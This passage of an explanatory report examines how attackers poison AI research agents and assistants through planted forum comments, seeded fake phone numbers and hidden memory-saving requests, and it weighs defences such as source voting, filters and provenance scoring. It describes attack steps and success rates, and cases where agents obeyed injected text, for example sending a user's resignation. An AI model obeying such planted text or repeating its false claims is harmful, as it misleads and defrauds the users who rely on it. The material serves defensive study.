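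The end of a thread is the worst place for an attacker's comment, and a real attacker might use fake votes to move it up. In other ways the simulator made the attack too easy. Every planted comment stayed online, whereas a moderator might have deleted it before any agent read it. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model. A report counted as a success if it contained the product's name, even if it expressed some doubt about the product.

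The researchers could not alter what commercial agents retrieve, so they checked only which sources those agents cite. User-generated pages supplied 3 of the 748 citations in reports by OpenAI's Deep Research and 623 of the 5,157 in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in 19 reports. An attacker could probably get Gemini to retrieve text by posting it on user-generated pages, but the study does not show how often Gemini would repeat such text. OpenAI's agent may have read forum pages without citing them.

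### A fake compound in health reports

The team also tested a subject where bad advice could injure someone. It collected Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take research peptides, longevity drugs or similar compounds, most of which have little formal evidence supporting them. An AI model turned each post into a question, keeping details such as doses and other medicines. The planted text was a fake testimonial about switching from the real compound to an invented one. The agent recommended the invented compound 10% of the time.

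One Co-STORM report combined the testimonial with a real statistic. The agent had found a review site where 19% of users said the original drug had not worked well for them. The report repeated this figure and added that some had switched to the invented compound for better results. A reader who looked up the 19% would have found it on the review site, and might then have trusted the rest of the sentence more.

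### What forum moderators are seeing

Companies were already trying to influence chatbots through Reddit when the study came out. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a community interested in supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were using the forum to appear in AI answers. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026), members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads.

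A moderator later described one attempt to 404 Media, which reported it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. Once the thread had attracted comments, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. The moderators, who believe the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, deleted the thread.

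Such a post is hard to recognise because real people recommend apps and restaurants too. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators cannot forbid a restaurant tip just because it might poison a language model. Triedman's explanation is that AI systems now rely on volunteer moderators and editors to judge sources, and that these volunteers are under growing pressure from advertisers. A Reddit spokesperson replied that the company has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

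Marketers also report successes. Zhang and colleagues cite a case study that credits a persona-based Reddit campaign with making a brand more visible in language models, and a post by someone whose client became a top option in an AI answer that cited a Reddit thread. People who sell such campaigns have an obvious reason to say they work. A criminal could use the same method to try to get an AI system to give out a fake customer-service number.

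### From PoisonedRAG to product rankings

Research on retrieval poisoning began with an easier target than the open web. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced PoisonedRAG, an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from fetched documents. They assumed that the attacker could add documents to the collection that a system searches. A few planted documents, typically five per question, were enough to make a model give a false answer of the attacker's choice. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) placed one such passage among ten, and two small open models gave the attacker's answer to between 37% and 80% of short factual questions.

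Later attacks needed fewer documents. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question, written as news that an older answer was out of date, and succeeded on 61–91% of questions. The highest rates came from a collection with fewer than 130 genuine passages, so the planted documents had little competition. The Cornell Tech experiment is more realistic in this respect because its agents searched the web and often did not find the altered page.

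In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to shift opinions rather than spread false facts. They planted documents about subjects related to the one they wanted to influence. To persuade people that there is an AI bubble, for example, an attacker could target questions about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. A safeguard that covers only questions about "the AI bubble" would miss most of these documents. The method needed about seven documents per 100 questions, compared with 500 for PoisonedRAG. In a user study, 51% of participants moved towards the attacker's view, and more than 85% either noticed no manipulation or misjudged what it was about.

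*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant work for the office manager because it covers recommendations. An automated attacker edited one page in a fixed set of sources to try to move a real business to the top of a ranking. It had up to 20 attempts per trial and saw the model's answer after each one. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials on two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The winning edits worked about 80% of the time when the researchers repeated them in new sessions. Plain claims about rankings generally worked better than commands addressed to the model, so a defence against prompt injection would not be enough. The edited page was already among the sources when the test began, so exposure was 100%.

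Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, planting search results that promoted a particular brand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the brand, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of attacks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. Because the models differ so much, a buyer can learn little about any of them from results for GPT-4o-mini.

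A low score on that test does not prove safety either. Caville and colleagues promoted real businesses, which are more believable than unknown brands, and kept adjusting their text until it worked. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented software add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem and rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything. A research assistant that rejects every unfamiliar name will protect the office manager from fake products, but it will also hide good new ones.

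### Blocking forums and filtering text

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from reading user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This would have stopped every attack that targeted those sites. The number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average quality score, which another AI model assigned, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

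The researchers say that no defence they studied stops the attack without making reports worse, but a loss of 0.04 points is tiny. They argue that their quality measures barely capture what forums contribute, such as a customer's experience after two years with a product. That is plausible, though they did not measure it. The office manager might lose little by blocking forums when choosing antivirus software, because professional testers publish results, but for brunch in Detroit, local people's opinions may be the most useful evidence. An attacker could also get around the block by using a vendor's own website or a fake review site.

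Filtering individual passages is more selective. Some older attacks produced garbled text, which a program can detect because it is unusually unpredictable. The planted comments, which an AI model had written, were slightly more predictable than genuine ones, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would have deleted more real posts than fake ones.

A developer could instead have a language model judge whether each passage looks like manipulation. According to the paper, checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. The paper calls this prohibitively expensive, but the increases are smaller than that suggests. Accuracy is probably the bigger difficulty, because a paid recommendation and a sincere one can contain the same words. The team did not test how well such a check would work.

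When Chen and colleagues warned the agent to examine and compare sources, the attacks succeeded less often but still sometimes worked. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten agents and found that warnings made them check more, but that checking rarely led them to drop a false claim they had already accepted. Checking is therefore more likely to catch a false claim if it happens before the agent adds the claim to its notes.

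Filtering the finished report is harder still, because the attack changes only a sentence or two. Zhang and colleagues found that manipulated reports were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on different questions within the same topic were to each other. A developer could rerun the research without forum pages and flag any product that disappears, but this would double the cost and also flag good products that only forum users discuss.

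### Ten sources and one planted page

Xiang and colleagues developed a defence that does not require anyone to recognise the planted text. Their system, RobustRAG, shows the model one source at a time, collects a separate answer from each, and then takes a vote. A planted page can therefore change only its own vote, whereas in an ordinary system it can affect how the model reads all the other pages.

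Suppose the agent finds ten pages and one is planted. If six of the nine clean pages favour product A and three favour product B, the planted page can raise B's total to four, and A still wins. If the clean pages split five to four, the planted page can produce a tie. The result is guaranteed only if:

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of planted pages

The votes on the left come from the clean pages alone. Here are some other cases with ten pages:

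| Planted pages | Votes from clean pages | Lead | Worst result | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 6, B 3 | 3 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 1 | A 5, B 4 | 1 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 3 | A 5, B 2 | 3 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 4 | A 6 | 6 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 5 | A 5 | 5 | 5 to 5 | No |

If five of the ten pages are planted, the guarantee does not hold even if all the clean pages agree. The guarantee also covers only which answer wins, so if most of the clean pages are wrong, the system will reliably give the wrong answer.

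The researchers tested the method with one planted passage among ten. On multiple-choice questions, Meta's Llama 2 7B answered 79% correctly without the defence and 78% with it. The defence guaranteed correct answers to at least 69% of these questions, whatever the planted passage contained. For short answers in the model's own words, the guarantee covered only 26–38% of questions. The defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, depending on the task and method.

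Voting works well against the Cornell Tech attack because one forum comment affects only one page. The developer has to count that page once, even if ten searches return it. For free-form answers, one version of RobustRAG keeps only the words that appear in enough of the separate answers. With the researchers' settings and ten usable answers, a word had to appear in at least two. A fake antivirus product mentioned in only one comment would not have reached the report, but two planted pages could have been enough to include it.

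An attacker can therefore respond by planting several pages that seem independent. Chen and colleagues found that success rose with the number of different sources supporting a claim, while repeating the same source made no difference. Three fake sources of different kinds succeeded in 25% of cases on average, and in 37% when they also cited one another. A vote that counts web addresses would count these as three independent sources. The developer would have to check who owns the sites, when they appeared and whether they all rely on one original claim, which is difficult when the attacker has hidden the connection.

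Votes also tend to split on questions about the best product. If nine honest reviewers name six different antivirus products, the leader may be only one vote ahead, and a single planted page could produce a tie. Voting also favours products that many people have already written about, which further disadvantages new companies. Voting works best when each source can answer the whole question. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complicated question into simpler ones and voting on each, but have not tested this.

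A research assistant could keep products that only one page supports and label them in the report, for example with "One anonymous forum comment recommends this product." The office manager would then know to look for other evidence before buying, and the report could still include good products that few people have reviewed. The label would have to appear beside the recommendation, because a numbered citation to Reddit looks much like one to a testing laboratory.

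## Fake customer-service numbers in AI answers

Fraudsters are planting fake phone numbers on the live web, whereas the Cornell Tech team planted fake products only in simulated search results. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a large campaign to plant such numbers and named it Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the campaign leads ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview to give out false contact details for airlines, travel sites and banks.

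### From a web page to a call centre

Fraudsters use retrieval poisoning to pass off a phone number they control as the customer-service line of a well-known company. They publish the number in many places, such as reviews, social media posts and files on other organisations' websites. When a customer asks an AI system how to reach the company, the system searches the web, finds the number on several pages, and presents it as fact. The caller reaches a professional-sounding operator who offers to change a flight or cancel a booking, then charges far more than the official price or asks for card details.

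The security firm CYJAX points out that the victims of this scam call the fraudsters, who would usually have to call them. People who dialled the number themselves have less reason to be suspicious, and no browser or email filter can warn them during the call.

The consumer advocate Couch-Friedman (2026) describes in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* how Marcia Hannon needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The number on her tickets no longer worked, and after more than an hour in the airline's online chat she still had 47 people ahead of her. She called a number that Google displayed, and someone answered immediately. He emailed her an authorisation form with the Swiss logo. Moments after she signed it, a merchant with no connection to the airline charged her card $4,500. A company that makes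 its staff this hard to reach creates a data void that fraudsters fill.

### Targets, false answers and victims

The researchers built a detection system that has found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. They also report thousands of new malicious posts a day. These figures don't show how often the attacks succeeded. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), another press account, says that AI systems present the false details as genuine "in some cases", but neither article reports how many brands this happened to. Adding a brand probably takes little work, since a fraudster can reuse a page with a different company name. CYJAX found more than 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, and the pages for each airline had a similar structure.

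Other people had already documented specific false answers. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) investigated a number that had fooled Alex Rivlin, who owns a Las Vegas real estate company, and found that Google and ChatGPT also gave it out for other cruise lines. Aurascape, which sells AI security software, tested questions about airlines in late 2025. Android Authority relays a similar report from a Reddit user.

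| Company the user wanted to reach | System that gave a false number | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Caribbean | Google's AI Overview | Rivlin, a victim |
| Disney and Princess cruises | Google and ChatGPT | The Washington Post's reporter and a search analyst |
| Emirates | An AI assistant and Google's AI Overview | Aurascape |
| British Airways | An AI assistant | Aurascape |
| Southwest Airlines | Google's AI Overview | A Reddit user |

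Aurascape believed it had found the first real campaign of this kind, but the Post had described the same fraud months earlier. ZeroFox (2025), another security firm, also found fake support numbers in files on university and government sites. Security firms benefit from alarming findings, so the evidence from the Post and Couch-Friedman is especially useful. It confirms that the fraud is real and that Google and ChatGPT have spread fake numbers, but not the figure of 374.

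Only a few victims have told their stories publicly. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 for a shuttle to his ship, saw two more false charges the next day, cancelled his card and got the charges reversed. American Express flagged Hannon's payment as suspicious. Neither case has a known link to the Dark Sourcery posts, and the number Hannon called may have come from an ordinary search result. Couch-Friedman says she regularly helps travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a number that Google recommended. The true number of cases is probably much higher than the number of complaints, because a customer who pays an inflated fee and receives a valid ticket may never realise they weren't talking to the airline.

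### Copies on trusted sites

Fraudsters break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and add files that the administrators do not notice, according to Couch-Friedman. An AI developer can block a propaganda site and lose little of value, but blocking a university's site would also remove thousands of good pages. The university can delete the file once someone finds it, but the false number will still be on other sites. Archives may also have saved the file, and Dark Sourcery found that AI systems continued to take the false number from such copies.

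AI systems may keep giving a fake number for some time after every copy of it is removed. OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages behind the false cruise number seemed to be gone, but that ChatGPT's information can take time to update. Checking only the systems' answers can also miss fake numbers in their sources. In several of Aurascape's tests, the AI system gave the correct number but had drawn on pages that contained fraudulent ones.

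The copies also weaken defences that rely on a vote among sources. According to Lasker, people are vulnerable in the same way because they trust a phone number more when several sources seem to confirm it.

A phone company can make every copy of a fraudulent post harmless at once by disconnecting the number, even if removing individual posts is futile, as Globes concludes. An AI developer can also block the number instead of tracking down each page. Reused numbers are also easy to spot. Aurascape received the same one for Emirates and British Airways, competitors that are unlikely to share a reservations line. Software could flag any number that different pages attribute to unrelated companies. Fraudsters can switch to new numbers, but they then have to publish each one widely enough for AI systems to find it.

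### Who should deal with a false number?

The researchers reported their findings to Google, OpenAI and some of the affected companies. Globes has published the replies as the researchers describe them.

Google excluded misleading AI answers from its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company says such a programme is the wrong format for problems with content and asks people to report them through its products instead. There is a good case for this, because wrong answers are so common that paying for each one would be unworkable. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a marketing agency's test, and many of those errors probably involved no fraudster. Reward programmes are already struggling with the volume of reports.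 Baba Aissa's *L'IA a tué (pour l'instant) l'un des programmes de sécurité de Google* (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source software on 1 October 2026 because automated submissions, almost none of which described a real flaw, had overwhelmed that programme.

A 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded misleading content generated "in your own session". This exclusion makes more sense for ordinary mistakes than for fraud, because in Dark Sourcery a stranger changes the answers that other people receive. Google's AI programme does accept some attacks that insert code into the company's own pages to help with phishing. A traveller who finds a fake number on a Google page loses the same money whether a fraudster inserted code or planted text that AI Overview repeated. Engineers have a reason to separate the two, because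 they can fix a coding flaw once, whereas planted text keeps reappearing. That may justify a different process for fraud reports, but not treating them as ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong film date.

OpenAI closed the researchers' report as not reproducible because its models' answers vary. Engineers who cannot reproduce a problem will struggle to find its cause or tell whether they have fixed it. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the same difficulty, in which staff may not know whether a report is wrong or the fault appears only once in a hundred attempts. But a rare fault can still hurt many people. If 100,000 people a month ask for an airline's number, 1% receive a false one, and 5% of those pay the fraudster, there will be 50 victims a month. Yet an engineer who asked the question once would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

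Most of the affected companies that replied said that nobody had breached their systems, so the problem wasn't their responsibility and they couldn't fix it. An airline cannot edit ChatGPT's answers or delete a file from a university's server, but it knows better than anyone which numbers are its own. It can publish them clearly, check AI answers for false ones, and report any it finds.

A false answer should be treated as a vulnerability when an outsider has planted the information, other users receive it, and acting on it would cause them specific harm. A wrong number that the model made up is a quality problem and should go through ordinary feedback. OpenAI's rules may already allow for this distinction. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March considers other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".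 Blocking a fraudulent phone number seems to be such a step.

### Reproducing a rate instead of an answer

According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, problems reported to OpenAI's reporting programme must be consistently reproducible. For attacks in which planted text hijacks an AI agent, this means the attack must work at least 50% of the time. The rule allows for varying results, but the threshold would be far too high for fake phone numbers.

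A useful report would therefore show how often the false answer appears. It would include:

- the exact questions, product, model version, dates, country and language
- the number of attempts, each in a new conversation without saved memory, and the number of false answers
- the full answers and copies of the pages they cite
- evidence that the number is not the company's, preferably a statement from the company

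Suppose a researcher asks 200 times and gets the false number 12 times. The measured rate is 6%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%. If OpenAI's staff repeat the test with another 200 attempts, they should expect roughly a dozen false answers. If they get none, something has probably changed. For example, a page may have been removed.

A rare fault takes more attempts to detect. If each answer has probability p of containing the false number, and the attempts are independent, then:

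P(at least one false answer in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the fault occurs 10% of the time, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a fault that occurs 1% of the time takes 299. Software can run these tests automatically, so even 299 attempts are manageable.

The developer can go further by rerunning the model on the saved pages, with and without the planted ones, so that differences in search results don't affect the comparison. An outsider can only approximate this test because only the developer has a complete record of what its system retrieved.

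### Checking numbers before showing them

Search specialists Lily Ray and Mike Blumenthal told the Post that Google already has databases of vetted business information and should draw only on those. Ray would also remove AI Overviews from searches for business phone numbers. A Google spokesman replied that AI Overviews and search results are effective for common types of searches and that the company was working on rarer ones.

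Recognising every risky question in advance is hard. The Reddit user who received a false Southwest number had asked how to fix a misspelled name, not how to call the airline. The check should therefore apply to the answer. Software can compare any company phone number in a draft with a verified record before the user sees it.

If no record exists, the software can look for the number on the company's own website. It should not rely on university or government sites, because many of them have hosted fake numbers. It should also ignore pages where customers can post, such as support forums. If it cannot find the number, the AI system can link to the company's contact page instead. This would hide some genuine numbers, such as those of small regional offices, but that is a small loss compared with the benefit of keeping callers away from fraudsters.

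The software must also check links in the same way, matching the whole domain name because a fake one may differ by a single letter. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* that optimising phishing pages for AI search doubles their chances of appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

These checks depend on companies publishing their contact details where both software and customers can find them. Royal Caribbean told the Post that its number appears on its websites, apps and invoices, but Rivlin had looked for it in the app and couldn't find it.

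Developers also need a reporting channel that leads to quick action. Google's feedback tools can record which model gave the answer and the context, which helps diagnose the error. A fraud channel should also let verified companies report false numbers. Developers should share confirmed cases with each other, since the same fake cruise company number appeared in both Google and ChatGPT. They would need to check each report against the company's official site before blocking a number, because a malicious competitor could otherwise get a genuine one removed. Public records such as the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) help people recognise the pattern, but they do not stop a fake number from circulating.

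For now, an office manager who needs help with antivirus software should take the support number from the contract or invoice, or type the vendor's known web address into the browser. Paying by card offers some protection, as it did for Rivlin and Hannon, but Couch-Friedman warns that banks and card companies are refunding victims less often.

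## Hidden instructions saved in an assistant's memory

Unlike a fake phone number on the web, which affects only people who ask for that number, a false entry in an assistant's saved memory can influence many conversations. It affects only one user, but it can continue to do so even if the web page that supplied it has disappeared.

### How assistants save and recall things

Assistants save details that may be useful later, such as a preferred writing style, facts about a project or a standing request to cite sources. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In products such as ChatGPT, the model itself decides what to save and calls a tool to store it. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. When the user returns, the software gives the model either every saved entry or only those that seem relevant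 to the new question.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four occasions on which an assistant writes to its memory:

- a message or document explicitly tells it to remember something
- the developer's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems useful
- the software condenses a long conversation into a summary
- the assistant turns a task it has finished into a procedure for next time

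If the assistant is reading an outsider's text when it saves a memory, that text can end up in memory too. The model is bad at tracking who wrote which part of its input, so it can mistake a web page's sentence about what "the user prefers" for the user's own words. Most systems then store the entry without checking it. In later conversations, the model usually has no way to tell that the supposed preference came from a stranger.

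### The "Summarize with AI" button

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using this weakness to promote themselves. The method takes one click:

1. A blog post has a button that says "Summarize with AI". The button is a link to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude.
2. The link contains a prepared request, which the assistant's website puts in the reader's message box and runs.
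3. The request asks for a summary of the post. It also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. The assistant writes the summary and may save the second part as the reader's preference.
5. When the reader later asks about the same subject, the assistant may recall that preference and favour the company.

Microsoft used a fictitious productivity website to demonstrate how hidden instructions can be saved in an assistant's memory. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, a screenshot taken afterwards showed the site saved in the assistant's memory as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

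The button is harder to defend against than a sentence hidden in a document because it puts the outsider's words in the user's own message box, where nothing indicates to the model that someone else wrote them. Users could notice the extra request, but someone who wanted a summary will probably read the summary and not the prompt.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive instructions were for the assistant to remember a whole paragraph of advertising. Free tools for making the buttons are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory", which helps explain why so many unrelated companies used the same method.

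The figure of 50 counts different texts, not how many people received or clicked the links, and it leaves out buttons on web pages that nobody shared by email. Microsoft also gives no figures for how often assistants saved the instruction, how long it lasted or whether it changed a later recommendation. The company says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Microsoft's findings are good evidence that businesses are trying to manipulate assistants' memories, but they do little to show that the attempts work.

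### A hypothetical cloud contract

Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented story. A finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud infrastructure suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends Relecloud, a fictitious company, and the firm signs a contract worth millions. Microsoft does not report any real purchase like this.

For the story to come true, the assistant has to save the instruction, recall it weeks later and let it affect the comparison. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these steps separately. They hid text in documents such as news articles and legal filings, asking the assistant to save a false memory about its user, and then tested the effect of such memories in new conversations. For GPT-5.5 and related questions, their results give:

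99.8% saved × 92% recalled × 54% affected the answer ≈ 50%

The researchers had used an AI system to improve the hidden text through repeated attempts. With a simple fake customer review instead, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory only 4.2% of the time, which would reduce the result to about 2%. Another 2026 paper, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, similarly cautions that an earlier claim of over 95% success in planting memories came largely from idealised or controlled settings.

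Neither 50% nor 2% is a good estimate for the finance chief. The companies' requests were much cruder than the optimised text, but they arrived as the user's own message, and assistants are supposed to save what users ask them to remember. The measurements also covered many kinds of false memory, and commercial manipulation was among the easiest to plant.

Pulipaka and colleagues also picked attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. They planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results confirm that real products were vulnerable, but because the attacks were preselected, they don't show how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

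The finance chief would still have to act on the advice. A contract worth millions normally involves quotes, references and several colleagues, so a planted memory is more likely to get a supplier shortlisted, or to determine a small purchase that nobody else reviews, such as the office manager's antivirus software.

### A planted memory compared with a planted page

A planted memory can bias an assistant's answers on different subjects, though only for one user. For example, an assistant that has saved a company as a trusted source on finance might favour it when answering questions about pensions, loans and accounting software. A false web page can mislead many people, but mostly on one subject.

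A false memory has a limited effect on answers about other subjects. When Pulipaka and colleagues asked questions unrelated to the false memory, the software recalled it only 3–8% of the time. Even when they made sure the model received the memory, it affected at most 6% of the answers. The rates were somewhat higher for agents carrying out tasks. An advertiser who wants to influence answers on many subjects therefore has to word the memory broadly.

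A planted memory is also harder to trace, because normally only the user can see an assistant's saved entries. A colleague who asks the same question will get a different answer, and both people may attribute the difference to chance. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation may reveal the saved entry, but the assistant may instead give plausible reasons unrelated to it.

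### How long the effect lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests how a single instruction planted in something an agent reads affects its later tasks, such as handling email and bank payments. The study compared five memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first set of tests, a plain instruction affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. A version optimised for each system affected 9% to 46%.

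In longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the effect faded in four of the five systems. In Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the model's context, it still appeared in about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions.

Harmless memories offer some protection because they compete with the planted one. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the instruction affected no later tasks in Letta and at most about 5% in any other system. A well-used assistant may therefore be safer than a new one. But the risk accumulates over many tasks. In a system called Memora, the agent followed the planted instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

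Planted memories can also multiply. An agent that acts on a false instruction may save a record of what it did, and this record repeats the instruction. With the optimised text and a system called A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that recalled the instruction drew at least partly on such copies. The instruction may therefore remain in memory even after a user finds and deletes the original entry.

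### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Programmers have largely solved SQL injection, an older problem that looks similar, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. They send commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats a visitor's text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this remedy does not work for LLMs. An LLM predicts the next token from all the text it has received, and nothing inside it firmly separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prefer its user's instructions, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

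OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trained an AI system to attack its browser agent, then trained the agent to resist the attacks that system found. In one attack, a malicious email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. This kind of training makes attacks harder, but it cannot cover every possible wording.

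David C therefore recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule is that an assistant reading a stranger's text should have no more power than the stranger. A stranger may not write to the assistant's memory, so the assistant could not write to it either while reading the stranger's page. This would make the assistant less convenient, because it could no longer save a flight time from an airline's email by itself. The rule also does not stop a false claim on the page from affecting the current answer.

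### Separating instructions from content

A weaker form of separation is to put markers around outside text and tell the model not to save anything from it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this defence. They also tested a set of strict rules against saving, which an AI system had refined. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory. For the two columns with defences, the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

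| Model | No defence | Refined rules | Markers and simpler rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

Both defences helped every model, but neither was best for all of them, so a developer has to test the defence on its own product. The refined rules had held Kimi to 6.2% before the researchers adapted the attack. Testing only with unchanged attacks can therefore greatly overstate how well a defence works.

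These defences would probably do little against the summary button. With the saving rules in place, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember, as they should, and the button's request looks exactly like a direct request from the user. However, the assistant's website can detect that the text came from a link. It could wait for the user to press "send", or turn off saving in any conversation that starts from a link. Either measure would inconvenience users very little and would not depend on the model recognising an attack.

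Filters that look for suspicious wording are less reliable. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors, and the best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that biased opinions containing no instruction could enter an agent's memory through an add-on. Its check on saved entries caught 82.1% of these opinions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless entries. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing checks made when an entry is saved are much less effective against attacks subtler than direct corruption.

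Saving less to memory would also help. Dash and colleagues compared two agents running on the same model. Hermes, which saves freely, stored the planted text in 67% of tests, while OpenClaw, which is more selective, stored it in 34%. The agents differ in other ways, so the saving rules may not explain the whole gap.

### Asking the user before saving

Asking users to confirm before the assistant saves a memory would work well against the summary buttons. Someone who clicked for a summary and then saw "Save Relecloud as your preferred cloud supplier?" would have good reason to refuse. But people who get such questions all day will start approving them without reading. To ask less often, the assistant could request confirmation only for entries that name a company, change its future behavior or come from outside text.

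The question should appear in a separate window that shows the exact entry and its source, because attackers can exploit a "yes" given in the chat. In one attack, Dash and colleagues planted text instructing the assistant to save something the next time the user gave an ordinary "yes". OpenClaw saved the planted instruction in 68% of those tests.

### Recording where a memory came from

Provenance records would let users see that an entry came from a certain website on a certain day, and delete everything else from the same source. They could also help software decide what to save. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built a filter with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, an AI model scores the source from 0 (unknown) to 1 (the user) and the type of content from 0 (a fact) to 1 (an instruction). Ordinary code then calculates the risk:

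risk = type × (1 − source)

The filter rejects anything with a risk of 0.6 or more. An instruction (1.0) in an untrusted email (0.2) scores 0.8, so the filter blocks it. A preference (0.5) in the same email scores only 0.4 and gets through if it seems useful enough. The summary button's request would score 0 because it appears to come from the user, so the formula depends on the source being recorded correctly.

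The strictest level uses a longer checklist and a second AI model, and works best alongside another check that runs when the assistant recalls an entry. The two together reduced the average attack success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on a small Llama model. Without the defence, the planted memories changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time. The agents remained almost as useful as before, but Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the filter.

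### Expiry dates and log searches

Letting memories expire limits how long an undetected entry can do harm, but the right period is hard to choose. The finance chief clicked the button only weeks before asking for advice, so a three-month limit would not have helped, while a one-week limit would delete most of what makes memory useful. A developer could set a short limit for entries from outside text and a long one for things the user typed. Copies would have to keep the original's date, or the planted instruction's expiry period would restart every time the assistant used it. Yang and colleagues did not test expiry, so its benefit is inferred rather than measured.

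Companies can also search their records for suspicious links. Microsoft has published searches that check email, Teams messages and clicks for links to AI assistants, including links whose prepared requests contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". These searches are easy to run, but they miss other wordings and clicks on personal devices, and Microsoft's search tool covers at most 30 days of raw data. The matches give the security team a list of people who should open their assistant's memory settings and delete any entries they don't recognise, although a match doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything.

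## Bias built in by the developer: DeepSeek-R1 and Grok

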